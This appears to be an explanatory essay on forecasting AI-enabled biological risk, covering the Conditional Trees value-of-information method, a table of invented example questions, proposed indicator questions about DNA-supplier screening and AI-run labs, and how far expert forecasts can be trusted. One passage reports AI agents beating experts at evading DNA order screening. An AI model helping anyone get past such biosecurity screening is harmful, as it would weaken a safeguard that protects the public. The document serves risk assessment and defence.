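Forecasters have limited time, and the answers to many questions about AI wouldn't change anyone's plans. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding the useful questions. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a distant outcome, then for earlier events that would change that probability, and then for the new probability if each event happens. These events form the branches of a tree leading to the outcome. The researchers rank each question by its value of information, meaning how much its answer would change the main forecast on average. A question has a low value if it asks about an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen, or about one that everyone already expects.

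Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic next year at 1% and considers three questions. All the numbers are invented. The last column gives the average size of the change, a simpler measure than the one McCaslin and colleagues used.

| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new laboratory trial find that AI makes beginners five times as successful? | 20% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.80 points |
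| Will police catch a group using AI to make a dangerous virus? | 1% | 10% | 0.91% | 0.18 points |
| Will a model score above 70% on the virology test? | 90% | 1.05% | 0.55% | 0.09 points |

For the first question, about the trial, a yes would raise the forecast by 2 points and a no would lower it by 0.5. The average size of the change, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points. The forecaster learns less by asking about the arrest because the answer will almost certainly be no, even though an arrest would be far more shocking than the trial result. A planner who can fund only one of these should therefore fund the trial.

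McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions from the answers, and had eight superforecasters judge them. They then compared some of these with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. But answering even the best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty. The sample of forecasters was also very small, and they spent no more than a minute on each question.

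A deeper weakness is that the method relies on the forecasters' own sense of what is likely. Early in 2025 most of them would have given AI little chance of matching the best virologists within months, so that question would have ranked low even though the answer was about to be yes. A planner could guard against this by keeping a few questions on the list because a yes would have large consequences, even when forecasters think it unlikely.

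### Three questions for biological risk

A planner can also choose questions to find out which future is arriving. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to combine scenarios with forecasts, by writing groups of questions whose answers give early signs of each scenario. For biological risk, three such questions might be:

- If inspectors place 1,000 disguised orders for dangerous DNA with suppliers around the world in 2028, will suppliers fill fewer than ten?
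- By the end of 2028, will a government institute report that an AI agent with biological software and an automated laboratory has made a harmless virus without help from a trained biologist?
- In December 2028, will the median expert think a cyberattack that kills 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion of damage is more likely in the following year than a human-caused epidemic of the same size?

If suppliers caught inspectors' test orders for dangerous materials, that would be evidence of a real decline in risk, because attackers would have lost a source of materials regardless of what AI could tell them. The inspectors should use AI to disguise some of the orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already outperformed the median expert at evading this kind of screening, so a test that used only poorly disguised orders could suggest a decline that hasn't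 happened.

The second would show the risk changing form. For years, trials could keep finding that chatbots give beginners no uplift while AI agents learned to do the laboratory work themselves. A planner who followed only those trials would be wrongly reassured.

The third question is whether cyber risk displaces biological risk as the dominant threat. The rise of cyber risk at OpenAI cannot settle this. Comparing the two threats at the same level of harm is fairer, but the answer still depends on expert opinion, which has not been a reliable guide to AI.

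### How far to trust the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has found more than once that its median expert underestimates AI progress, and the superforecasters also underestimated it on the virology test. Simple extrapolation might have done better. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 26.9% to 33.6% on the test between its June and October 2024 versions. A straight line through those two scores reaches 43.8%, the leading model's score in the original study, in about April 2025. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and TIME published the scores only after the survey, but someone who had been testing models throughout would have had some warning.

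Raising every forecast to correct for this would be a mistake, because forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory trial. Their median prediction was that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. This limited evidence suggests that people expect AI to pass tests later than it does and overestimate how much the tested abilities help beginners. A planner might therefore move the dates in forecasts of test scores earlier and leave forecasts of harm unchanged.

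The main forecast is almost impossible to check, because a year without an epidemic is very weak evidence about the yearly risk. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, about 190 years without one would have to pass before the record favoured the first forecaster by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the second by five to one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it. The researchers who ran the study argued in Wish Pittsburgh that even if readers doubt the exact numbers, the results as a whole point in an ominous direction. That is a fair use of the results, but a government deciding how much to spend also needs to know the size of the risk.

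Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September 2026 that a major biological incident was possible within a year, but he gave no probability. Parry and colleagues' forecasters made related predictions that are easier to check. They predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the laboratory trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They also said that if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A new trial would test the predicted success rates, and a new survey would show whether the forecasters revised their outbreak forecast as they said they would.

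A forecast can also change the outcome. If a government reads that the risk is 1.5%, requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and no epidemic follows, the forecast may look like a false alarm. The institute's study avoids part of this problem by giving separate figures with and without safeguards. Only one of those scenarios can happen, so nobody can compare the other figure with real events. Researchers can still check the reasoning that connects the two figures, for instance by testing whether screening stops dangerous orders and whether filters stop determined users.

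If a finance ministry saw a risk forecast of 0.4% and wanted to stop paying for inspections of DNA suppliers, it would also need a forecast of the risk without those inspections.
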